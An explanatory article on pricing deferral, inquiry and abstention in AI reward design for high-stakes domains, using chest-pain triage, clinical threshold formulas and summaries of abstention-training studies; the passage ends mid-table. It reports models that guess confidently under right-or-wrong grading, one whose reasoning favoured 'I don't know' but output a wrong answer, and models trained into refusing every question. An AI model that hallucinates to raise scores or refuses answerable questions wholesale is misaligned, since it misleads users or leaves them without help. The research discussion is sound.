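# Pricing deferral and further inquiry when rewarding AI answers in high-stakes domains

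## Answering, asking and handing over: the choice a reward has to value

A reward specification is the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour, and training pushes the system to raise that score. For a system that answers questions in medicine, law or finance, the rule has to value asking for more information and passing the question to somebody better placed to decide it, as well as right and wrong answers. Doctors have worked since the 1970s on the mathematics of a very similar choice between treating a patient, testing first and doing nothing. AI developers decide how to value these options each time they write a reward, often without noticing.

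Suppose a 52-year-old man tells a health chatbot that his chest has felt tight since breakfast and asks whether he should worry. OpenAI launched one such product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a first point of contact for people with symptoms, with no clinician to catch a mistake. The chatbot has only the man's one-sentence message, with no examination or blood test. It can commit to an answer, seek more information, or leave the decision to others by abstaining or deferring.

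### What each option can gain and lose

To commit is to give a final answer or diagnosis, or to act, on the information in hand, for instance by telling a man with chest pain that he probably has a strained muscle and it will pass. *Causes of chest pain in primary care* (Haasenritter, Biroga and colleagues, 2015) reviewed studies of people who took chest pain to a general practitioner. In the most reliable studies, pain from the chest wall accounted for between a quarter and a half of cases, while acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks, accounted for 1.5 to 3.6 percent. So the reassuring answer is usually right, and it comes at once. When it is wrong, the man may sit at home through a heart attack. Martha Gulati, who chaired the committee behind the US chest-pain guidelines, stressed in *New guidelines help doctors diagnose chest pain* (Merschel, 2021)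 that heart muscle is lost as time passes.

Inquiry is any step that gathers information before committing: a question to the user, a test, a document search. The answer to one question can greatly change how likely a diagnosis is. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer from the National Academies Press, reports that over 90 percent of men whose chest pain is typical of angina and closely tied to exertion have coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that feed the heart. When exertion brings on the pain less predictably, about two-thirds do. But questions take time, and tests can do harm. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality points out that a test may expose a patient to toxic substances or lead to unnecessary care. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2021), people at low risk don't need urgent testing for coronary disease.

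Abstention means declining to answer without arranging a further step. Its main attraction is that a reply such as "I can't give medical advice" can't be a wrong diagnosis, but the man has lost a minute and still has no help.

Deferral passes the case to a person or another system that will decide it. For example, the American Heart Association tells people with sudden chest pain to call 911, while accepting that most of them will turn out to have no heart problem. Deferral is usually the safe choice for any one patient, but the drawbacks add up across many patients. According to *Ruling out acute coronary syndrome in primary care*, a Dutch trial protocol, general practitioners send roughly 40 to 70 percent of their chest-pain patients to hospital, and only 10 to 20 percent of those turn out to have acute coronary syndrome. The others help to crowd emergency departments and undergo tests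 that carry their own risks. *The HEART-GP strategy for ruling out acute coronary syndrome*, the protocol of another Dutch trial, explains that a GP's usual tools cannot safely rule the syndrome out, so national guidelines recommend a low threshold for referral. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that sending someone to too little care is the worse mistake because it can delay or rule out life-saving treatment, while sending someone to too much care mainly adds to the use of health services.

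Whether a response commits to an answer or defers depends on the question. "Go to the emergency department" is a deferral if a patient asked what is wrong with him. If he asked how urgently he needs to be seen, the same words are a final answer that a grader can mark right or wrong.

### Probability before and after a test

All of these gains and losses depend on how likely the dangerous explanation is. Doctors call the probability of disease before a test result the pretest probability, and the probability afterwards the post-test probability. AHRQ recommends teaching how to get from the first to the second by counting patients.

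*Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact* reports that 10 to 15 percent of people with chest pain in an emergency department have acute coronary syndrome. If ten out of 100 such people have it, the pretest probability is 10 percent. Suppose all 100 take a test that misses one in ten of the people who have the syndrome and raises a false alarm for one in ten of those who don't.

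| | Has the syndrome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Negative result | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 9 of 10. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 81 of 90. Both are 90 percent, but only 9 of the 18 people who test positive have the disease, so the post-test probability after a positive result is 50 percent. After a negative result, it is 1 in 82, or a little over 1 percent.

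A positive result from the same test means much less in general practice. With a pretest probability of 3 percent, 30 patients in 1,000 have the syndrome. The test is positive for 27 of them and falsely positive for 97 of the other 970, so a patient with a positive result has a 27 in 124, or about 22 percent, chance of having the syndrome. Both counts are applications of Bayes' theorem. The 22 percent is approximate because it assumes that the test performs equally well in both settings, and Haasenritter and colleagues cite evidence that the accuracy of a patient's history, treated as a test, changes with how common the disease is.

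It isn't obvious which starting figure applies to a man typing at home, because he has not yet decided to see anybody and so is neither a GP's patient nor an emergency patient. The available figures vary widely. In an earlier review by some of the same researchers, which covered studies mostly from hospitals and emergency departments, the median share of patients with acute coronary syndrome or a heart attack was 37 percent, at least ten times the general-practice figure.

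A question such as "does it come on when you climb stairs?" has a sensitivity and a specificity, just as a blood test or a scan does, and the answer shifts the probability by the same arithmetic. A theory that doctors built for laboratory tests can therefore also apply to a chatbot's questions.

A probability is useful here only if it can be trusted, which depends partly on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system gives each of a thousand people a 10 percent chance of acute coronary syndrome, and about a hundred of them have it, the system is well calibrated at that level. Clinicians generally overestimate the chance that a patient has the disease they are considering, both before and after testing, according to AHRQ. Calibration alone is not enough, because a chatbot that gave every general-practice patient the same 3 percent chance could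 be perfectly calibrated without helping to tell one patient from another.

### How a reward shapes behaviour

Developers use reward specifications in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes the basic setup for language models. The training program draws a question from a dataset, the model generates a response, and a scorer returns a number, traditionally by comparing the response with a reference answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to raise the expected reward, which is the average over the responses the model might give. A response that has a 30 percent chance of earning one point and otherwise earns nothing has an expected reward of 0.3.

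Only what the score measures affects training. Even if the designers care a great deal about crowded emergency departments, a scorer that checks only the diagnosis does not distinguish a needless referral from a necessary one.

Calibration is also separate from reward. A designer can set the points so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is high. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rule of this kind and cautions that it gives the model an incentive but doesn't guarantee that the model knows its true chance of success. A model that badly overrates its own answers will keep giving them even under the most carefully designed scoring rule.

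### Prices that nobody chose

Every reward specification assigns a value to inquiry, abstention and deferral, even if its designers were thinking only about answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the standard rule for short factual questions, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, including expressions of uncertainty. Under this rule, "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong answer, even one that tells a man having a heart attack that he has pulled a muscle. The rule favours guessing because any guess with some chance of being right has an expected reward above zero.

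Most public tests that developers use to compare models grade answers only as right or wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that this grading gives no credit to a response that expresses uncertainty or asks for clarification. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Right-or-wrong grading cannot distinguish appropriate abstention from failure, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues about four such tests. Although benchmarks are not strictly training rewards, their grading still shapes models because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind.

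Whether a score that counts only right answers penalizes asking a question depends on whether the conversation continues afterwards. Suppose the chatbot's best guess about the man's chest has a 60 percent chance of matching the reference diagnosis, and one good question would raise this to 80 percent (both numbers are invented). If the grader marks the first reply and stops, guessing earns 0.6 on average and asking earns zero. If the system may ask, read the reply and then answer, asking raises the expected score to 0.8. Because this second set-up has no penalty for questions, even a tenth question that lifts the chance from 80 percent to 80.1 is worth asking. The system is rewarded for asking as long as each question helps slightly, up to the turn limit set in training, even though the man may have left the conversation long before then.

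Search tools raise the same difficulty. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study systems that look things up before answering. They point out that rewarding only the final answer encourages searching, because searches often help on hard questions, but gives no signal about whether a particular search was needed. Designers who use such a reward rely on an assumption stated in *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), that training on final answers will by itself produce good searching. It might, but the reward does nothing to discourage a wasted search if the answer is right. Designing a better reward is not simple either. *SpeakRL* (2025), on training models to ask clarifying questions, lists as an open challenge the design of a reward that defines when to ask and what to ask.

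A deliberately chosen reward for abstaining can still be a poor one. *Abstain-R1* (2026) covers both answerable and unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1, to discourage needless refusals. On unanswerable questions, an explicit "I don't know" earns 0.3, and a further 0.7 if the model correctly identifies what was missing. The rule for unanswerable questions seems sensible for a chatbot that has heard only one sentence about a tight chest. The rule for answerable questions is harder to defend in medicine, because a question can be answerable in principle while the model has no idea of the answer, and the rule then scores a wrong diagnosis above an admission of ignorance. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* goes to the other extreme and gives an expression of uncertainty the same full point as a correct answer, so by the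 scoring alone a model would lose nothing by refusing every question.

### Chance, stakes and the cost of finding out

A sensible reward has to depend on the probability of being right, the stakes of each outcome, and the burden of learning more. A score that counts right answers reflects only the probability of being right, which can be misleading even when it is high. If 3 percent of general-practice patients with chest pain have acute coronary syndrome, a chatbot that told every such patient they did not have it would be right 97 times in 100 and would miss every heart attack.

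The stakes are what each outcome is worth to the people it affects, and they vary between questions even when the probability is the same. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They also note that OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A numerical reward must also specify how much better each outcome is than the next. In the 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That objection is fair for a general-purpose chatbot, but weaker for a system that only handles chest pain, where doctors already have to weigh a missed heart attack against an unneeded referral.

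How difficult and risky it is to learn more depends on where and when the question arises. Troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage, is a routine test in a city hospital, but a township health centre in rural China may not offer it. Asking the man whether the tightness comes on when he climbs stairs takes a few seconds, but the delay does far more harm if an artery is blocked than if he slept badly on one shoulder, and the chatbot can't distinguish the two. A question also isn't worth asking if every possible reply would lead to the same advice. For sudden chest pain, the US guidelines advise calling an ambulance before trying to find out anything else. "People shouldn't waste time trying to self-diagnose," Phillip Levy, who helped lead the guideline committee, told Merschel.

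## How the penalty for a wrong answer sets the confidence needed to commit

When no further test would help, or there is no time for one, someone has to act on a probability. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a method for calculating how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. The method applies when doubt remains after all the appropriate studies and the only choice left is whether to treat.

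Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. B is the benefit of treating someone who has it, meaning how much better off that person is with the treatment than without. H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it, again compared with leaving them alone. Treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth

pB − (1 − p)H

This is above zero when p is greater than H/(B + H). Dividing the top and bottom by H gives the treatment threshold:

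p = 1/(1 + B/H)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so the doctor doesn't need to measure either in units. If a treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the well, the threshold is 10 percent, and the doctor should treat many people who probably don't have the disease. The threshold rises to 50 percent if the benefit and harm are equal, and to 75 percent if the treatment harms the well three times as much as it helps the sick.

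### The same sum for a scored answer

Now suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns r. If p is the probability that the system's answer is right, answering earns p − (1 − p)λ on average. That is more than r when

p > (λ + r)/(1 + λ)

When r = 0, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who wrote in 1970 about recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

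The formula compares the same two losses as the doctors' formula. A system that answers wrongly when it could have abstained gets −λ instead of r, so it loses λ + r. A system that abstains when its answer would have been right gets r instead of 1, so it loses 1 − r. The two losses add up to 1 + λ, the denominator of the formula. The threshold is therefore the loss from answering wrongly divided by the sum of the two losses, which is H/(B + H) with H = λ + r and B = 1 − r.

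| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Reward for abstaining (r) | Answer only above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 1.86 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.99 |

The two rows that give 0.65 are the same rule on different scales. Subtracting 0.3 from each of the scores 1, 0.3 and −1, then dividing by 0.7, gives 1, 0 and −1.86. So a developer can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention or by penalizing errors more heavily, at least for a system that maximizes its expected score. Kalai and colleagues give the general version, in which a penalty of L for errors is equivalent to scoring errors at zero and awarding L/(1 + L) for abstaining.

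The formula also makes odd reward schemes easy to spot. For answerable questions, *Abstain-R1* sets λ = 0 and r = −1, which gives a threshold of −1, so a guess at any confidence level exceeds it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* sets λ = 0 and r = 1, and no answer can exceed the resulting threshold of 1.

High penalties also control the confidence threshold less precisely than they seem to. Raising λ from 1 to 9 raises the threshold by 40 percentage points, while raising it from 9 to 100 adds only nine. In that upper range, the system has to distinguish a 92 percent chance of being right from a 98 percent chance, so a small calibration error cancels the benefit of choosing λ carefully.

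### Stating the penalty in the question

In the 2025 version of their work, Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading (the top row of the table), abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer.

The 2026 version illustrates the result with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was more accurate, with 20.6 percent of its answers right to GPT-5-mini's 16.0 percent of all questions. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8 percent of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8 percent, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. With a penalty of λ = 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini would average −0.56 points a question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

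Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state its own confidence threshold, t, and the penalty for a mistake, t/(1 − t), in wording that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident". They suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, for which the penalties are 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle one, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including India's JEE and formerly the American SAT, also penalize wrong answers and explain the marking in their instructions.

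If the grader applies a penalty without stating it, a model that often abstains does best under some penalties and one that rarely abstains does best under others, so developers would have to agree on which penalty is correct. If the question states the penalty, the best policy at any threshold t is to answer when the chance of being right is above t. The particular thresholds could then be arbitrary or even random. Kalai and colleagues call following this policy behavioral calibration. They also want penalties stated in the tests that developers already compete on, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, because a few extra hallucination tests would carry little weight against a long list of accuracy scores.

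The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary on the 2025 paper, replied that the idea was old but the claim that changing training and evaluation could fix the problem was new. The 2026 version agrees that error penalties are well established, citing Chow, and concedes that real users rarely state a threshold. The more damaging replies question whether a model changes its answers when it is told the penalty.

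### Do models act on a stated penalty?

The evidence is mixed but mostly discouraging. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA, with the scoring rule stated in each question. The models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

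Older models did worse, and on medical questions they didn't adjust to the penalty at all. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gave 11 models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an "I don't know" option and stated penalties (λ) of 1, 5, 25 and 100. On 1,273 questions from the medical exam set MedQA, no model abstained at any penalty, though they got between 6 and 36 percent of the questions wrong. At λ = 100, a model should answer only if it is 99 percent sure. Models were somewhat more cautious on the harder science questions of GPQA, where GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 4.9 percent with no penalty to 20.8 percent at λ = 100. On one arithmetic problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number as its final output. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the same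 pattern on three benchmarks, with models still answering almost everything at penalties where they should have abstained on most questions.

A model may ignore a stated penalty because it doesn't know its own chances, or because it doesn't apply the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates these causes by testing 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Moon then showed the models their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and had them choose whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring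 the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.037. Poor calibration can't explain this low score, because the prompt supplied the probability.

Prompts can still improve matters. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used prompts that stated the payoffs, asked for the model's confidence and listed a few principles about honesty. The payoffs were 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which puts the threshold at 0.70. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini went from answering 97 percent of questions to 56 percent, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53 to 36 percent. About 64 percent of its answers were therefore right, whereas a model that knew its chances and followed the rule would have answered only when it had a better than 70 percent chance of being right.

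Zong and colleagues found that the payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect. Moon reconciles this with the flat response to the threshold by suggesting that whether abstaining earns a reward matters more than how much it earns. If so, a stated penalty works largely as permission to say "I don't know", and the abstention rate alone can't show whether a model is applying the confidence threshold the penalty implies or abstaining just because it is allowed to.

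One way around this is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, adjusted the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers, and used a separate program to compare them with t. This guaranteed that the models never answered more often as t rose. At t = 0.5, the method clearly beat the "I abstain" line. But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, the method did worse than the "I abstain" line at t = 0.75. An external threshold needs calibration data that resemble the cases the system will handle.

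### Training on the penalty

If telling a model the penalty has so little effect, a developer can train the model on it instead. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, using MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option, gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 questions with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that samples several responses to the same question and scores each against the others.

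| Reward for abstaining (r) | Threshold from the formula | Granite: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.38 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

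The results move in the direction the formula predicts. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, which is the threshold at r = −0.5, so abstaining should never raise the expected score there, and neither model abstained. At r = 0.3, Qwen declined 41 percent of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 27.3 to 10.3 percent. Under the rule it trained on, it averaged about 0.50 points a question, up from 0.40 before training.

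The amounts fit less well. At r = 0, Qwen gave as many wrong answers as before training and about ten points fewer right ones, so it got worse by its own scoring rule. Granite at r = 0 was right on roughly 71 percent of the questions it answered, so some questions apparently cleared the 0.65 threshold for r = 0.3, yet after training at r = 0.3 it refused every question. The test set held only about 100 questions, so a gap of ten points could be chance, but Granite's move from 7 percent abstention to 100 percent could not.

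Jha and colleagues also ran Granite on open-ended mathematics problems, where it initially almost never said "I don't know." Training with r = −0.25 left abstention at zero. The training algorithm can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes produces, so even a correctly set reward for abstaining has no effect on a model that never abstains. After a round of supervised training in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30 percent of the correct answers, Granite abstained on 39 percent of the problems at r = −0.5.

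Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty λ instead, keeping r at zero. They used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2 percent, and the model abstained on 5 to 10 percent of easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of hard ones, so it had learned something about which puzzles it was likely to get wrong. With λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

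They repeated the sweep with Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, testing it on 2,538 problems with 16 attempts at each. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent, but abstention rose from almost nothing to 34 percent and right answers fell from about 89 to 63 percent. The model gave up roughly three right answers for each wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer counts ten times as much as a right one, but not if they count equally. With λ = 1, it gave up far fewer right answers for each error avoided, getting 87.6 percent right and 6.25 percent wrong.

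When the λ = 1 model answered, it was right about 93 percent of the time, far above the 0.50 threshold. The threshold applies to the least certain question a system should answer, and most questions are easier than that one, so a system's average accuracy does not reveal its threshold.

Mohamadi and colleagues report a similar trade-off on the medical benchmark MedMCQA, and it carried over to MedQA, which the models hadn't trained on. They also tried to train one model to handle all the penalties by putting λ in the prompt and drawing it at random from five values. That model abstained only slightly more as the stated penalty rose, and it did not match the models trained for a single penalty. On present evidence, a developer who wants a different confidence threshold probably needs a different model, or a reliable way to apply the threshold outside the model.

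### When both mistakes are called "wrong"

All of these experiments use the same λ for every error. That is reasonable enough for exam questions but not for the man with the tight chest, as the arithmetic shows.

Suppose a chatbot has to tell each person with chest pain either "this is an emergency" or "this can wait", and it earns 1 for a correct answer and loses λ for either mistake. Let q be the probability of an emergency. Saying "emergency" earns q − (1 − q)λ on average, and saying "this can wait" earns (1 − q) − qλ. These are equal at q = 0.5 for every value of λ, so the chatbot will pick the more likely label however large the developer makes the penalty.

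Allowing abstention helps only a little. At λ = 9, the chatbot may reassure anyone whose chance of an emergency is below 10 percent, including the typical general-practice patient, whose chance is about 3 percent. Preventing that requires a λ above 32. But at λ = 33, the chatbot must also be 97 percent sure before it says "emergency", so it tells a man with a 90 percent chance of a heart attack "I don't know".

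The remedy is to give a missed emergency a penalty M and a false alarm a separate penalty F. Leaving abstention aside, "emergency" is now the better answer when

q > (1 + F)/(2 + F + M)

With F = 1 and M = 97, the threshold is 2 percent, so the chatbot sends the patient at 3 percent to hospital. This is the treatment threshold again. A false alarm lowers the reward from 1 to −F, a loss of H, and a miss lowers it from 1 to −M, a loss of B. Here B/H is 98/2, or 49. The numbers are invented, but a designer who wants the chatbot to send people to hospital at a 2 percent risk has to choose penalties that make B 49 times H.

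A flat reward for abstaining has the same fault. Answering "I don't know" does little harm to a man with a strained muscle, but it may harm a man with a blocked artery nearly as much as false reassurance would. Setting r = 0 for both treats abstaining as neutral, although in an emergency it is closer to a missed diagnosis.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores the size of errors, and call its three categories (right, wrong, "I don't know") a "false trichotomy" that at least improves on a false dichotomy. That seems a fair defence for a public benchmark, which has to suit many uses at once, but it is a weak one for rewarding a system that will triage patients.

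### Who should choose the ratio

Medical evidence can show how many people die from missed heart attacks and how many complications follow from unnecessary tests, but it can't settle how many unnecessary admissions are worth one death avoided. Mohamadi and colleagues, who study training rather than medicine, give both λ = 100 and λ = 10 as examples for medical diagnosis, which imply confidence thresholds of 0.99 and 0.91. On MATH, raising λ from 0 to 10 alone removed about 29 percent of the right answers. A drop of that size in medical diagnosis would leave many patients without an answer.

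AI developers now set the ratio, mostly by default. They are poorly placed to set it alone, because they don't suffer the heart attack or the wasted night in hospital, and they may lose customers if their product keeps saying "I don't know." Patients have a better claim to set it because they bear the harm, which varies from patient to patient. A hospital visit is harder for someone who lives four hours away and has no insurance than for someone who lives next door. But needless visits also burden other patients.

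Professional bodies already make such judgments publicly. The American Heart Association advises people to call 911 for sudden chest pain, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing an emergency. It doesn't publish this trade-off as a number, but people can hold it accountable in a way they can't hold a line in a training script. The law goes further by restricting who may answer. Zong and colleagues describe someone asking how long they have to sue after an accident. A friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, but a corporate lawyer who isn't licensed in that jurisdiction may break professional rules by answering, even if both would give the same deadline.

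Professional bodies could sensibly set a minimum penalty for a miss, and the hospital or company running the system could adapt it to local conditions. Patients could then shift the threshold within those limits, for example by asking for more caution. This would require the system to change its behaviour when given a different ratio, which neither the prompted models nor the one trained with λ in its prompt did reliably.

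## When a test or a question is worth its cost

The treatment threshold applies when a doctor has no useful test left. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first. The doctor can leave the patient alone, treat at once, or run a test and treat only if it is positive. The test is worth running only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, neither testing nor treating is worthwhile. Above the higher one, the test-treatment threshold, treating at once is better than testing first.

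### Treating, testing or doing neither

As before, treatment gains B for a patient who has the disease and loses H for one who doesn't, and doing neither counts as zero. Suppose B = 9 and H = 1, which puts the treatment threshold at 10 percent. If p is the probability of disease, treating at once is worth

9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

Now suppose there is a test with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and a cost of 0.1, in the same units as B and H. The cost stands for everything that people give up to get the result: money, discomfort, delay, and strictly also any further tests that it sets off. Among patients like this one, a share 0.9p have the disease and test positive, and treatment gains each of them 9. A share 0.2(1 − p) are healthy but test positive anyway, and treatment costs each of them 1. Everyone pays 0.1 for the test. Testing first is therefore worth

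0.9p × 9 − 0.2(1 − p) − 0.1 = 8.3p − 0.3

The value of testing, 8.3p − 0.3, is above zero when p is more than 3.6 percent, the testing threshold. Treating at once is better than testing when 10p − 1 is more than 8.3p − 0.3, which is true when p is more than 41.2 percent, the test-treatment threshold.

| Probability of disease | Treat at once | Test first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.80 | −0.13 | Neither (0) |
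| 5% | −0.50 | 0.12 | Test |
| 10% | 0 | 0.53 | Test |
| 30% | 2.00 | 2.19 | Test |
| 50% | 4.00 | 3.85 | Treat |

For any test with sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and cost c, the same steps give

testing threshold = [(1 − Sp)H + c] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − c] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B]

Even if the test is free (c is zero), it is useful only when the probability of disease is between the example's two thresholds, 2.4 and 47.1 percent. Outside that range, no result could change what the doctor does. At 2.4 percent, a positive result raises the probability to exactly 10 percent, the treatment threshold, and at 47.1 percent, a negative result lowers it to exactly 10 percent. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains the two thresholds this way. Any cost of the test narrows the range from both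 ends.

Higher stakes lower the whole range of probabilities at which a test is worth running. de Rooij and colleagues describe a study that inferred thresholds from doctors' choices in invented cases of patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, a rapid genetic test was worth running when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2 and 97 percent. For an unstable patient, the range was 0.08 to 23 percent, so both testing and immediate treatment without a test were justified at much lower probabilities.

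A testing range can also depend on an unstated judgment about the stakes. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology advised doctors not to test for stable coronary artery disease below a probability of 15 percent, to use non-invasive tests between 15 and 85 percent, and to diagnose the disease without them above 85 percent. It reasoned that these tests are right about 85 percent of the time, so testing outside that range would produce more wrong diagnoses than it prevented. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) points out that this ignores the cost of testing, c, and treats the benefit of treating a sick patient, B, as equal to the harm of treating a healthy one, H. Setting B = H and c = 0 in the formulas gives exactly 15 and 85 percent. If B were nine times H, the same test would be worth running from 1.9 to 38.6 percent. A reward that uses one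 λ for every error likewise counts a missed case and a needless treatment as equally bad.

### The value of information

A more general way to get the same thresholds is to calculate how much the test improves the decision. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. It equals the average value of the best decision after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, minus the value of the best decision without the result.

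At a 10 percent probability of disease, treating and not treating are both worth zero. Of 100 such patients, 27 will test positive, and a third of them have the disease. Treating someone with a one-in-three chance of disease is worth 2.33. The other 73 test negative, and the doctor does not treat them. The test is therefore worth 0.27 × 2.33, or 0.63, which leaves 0.53 after subtracting its cost of 0.10.

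The value of information has two classic definitions, which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares. In 1961, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer defined it as the expected increase in utility, or how good the outcome is for the decision-maker. In the later 1960s, Ronald Howard defined it as the buying price, the most the decision-maker should pay for the information. The two can differ for someone who dislikes risk, but they agree for a system that maximizes its average score when the reward subtracts the price of a question from that score.

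Böttcher and Felder derive both thresholds as the points where the value of information equals the cost of the test. In the example, the value is 8.3p − 0.2 below the treatment threshold and 0.8 − 1.7p above it, and each expression equals the test's cost of 0.1 at one of the two thresholds already found. Where either expression falls below zero, the true value is zero, because the doctor can ignore the result. The value is highest at the treatment threshold, where the doctor has least reason to prefer one action to the other. A test that cost more than 0.63 would not be worth running for any patient. Böttcher and Felder trace the expression for low probabilities to 1884, when the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used it to calculate the average profit from predicting tornadoes.

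The same test for the same disease is worth 0.63 for one patient and nothing for another. A reward that gives a flat bonus for every relevant question can't capture this variation, and would reward many questions whose answers make no difference.

### The malaria test in Burkina Faso

The World Health Organization advised health workers in malaria zones to give people with fever a rapid test and to give malaria drugs only to those who test positive. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) checked this advice against the thresholds for rural Burkina Faso, where most clinics have a nurse but no doctor. They used data from earlier studies of 5,220 patients.

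They first counted only deaths. They estimated that untreated malaria kills 3.7 percent of children under five who have it and 0.14 percent of older patients. They assumed that the drugs cause one death per 10,000 treatments, which they thought was probably too high. These figures give a treatment threshold of 0.3 percent for young children and 7.1 percent for everyone else. They then added monetary values of €0.71 for the test, €1 for a child's course of artemisinin combination treatment, €2 for an adult's, and €3,150 for each death averted.

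| Patient and season | Chance that malaria is causing the fever | Test between (deaths only) | Test between (with costs) | Best option with costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5, dry | 3.2% | 0.08–3.1% | 1.0–2.8% | Treat |
| Under 5, rainy | 63.1% | 0.2–3.2% | Never | Treat |
| 5 or over, dry | 1.7% | 1.8–89.9% | 50.6–54.7% | Neither |
| 5 or over, rainy | 25.1% | 3.0–60.9% | Never | Neither |

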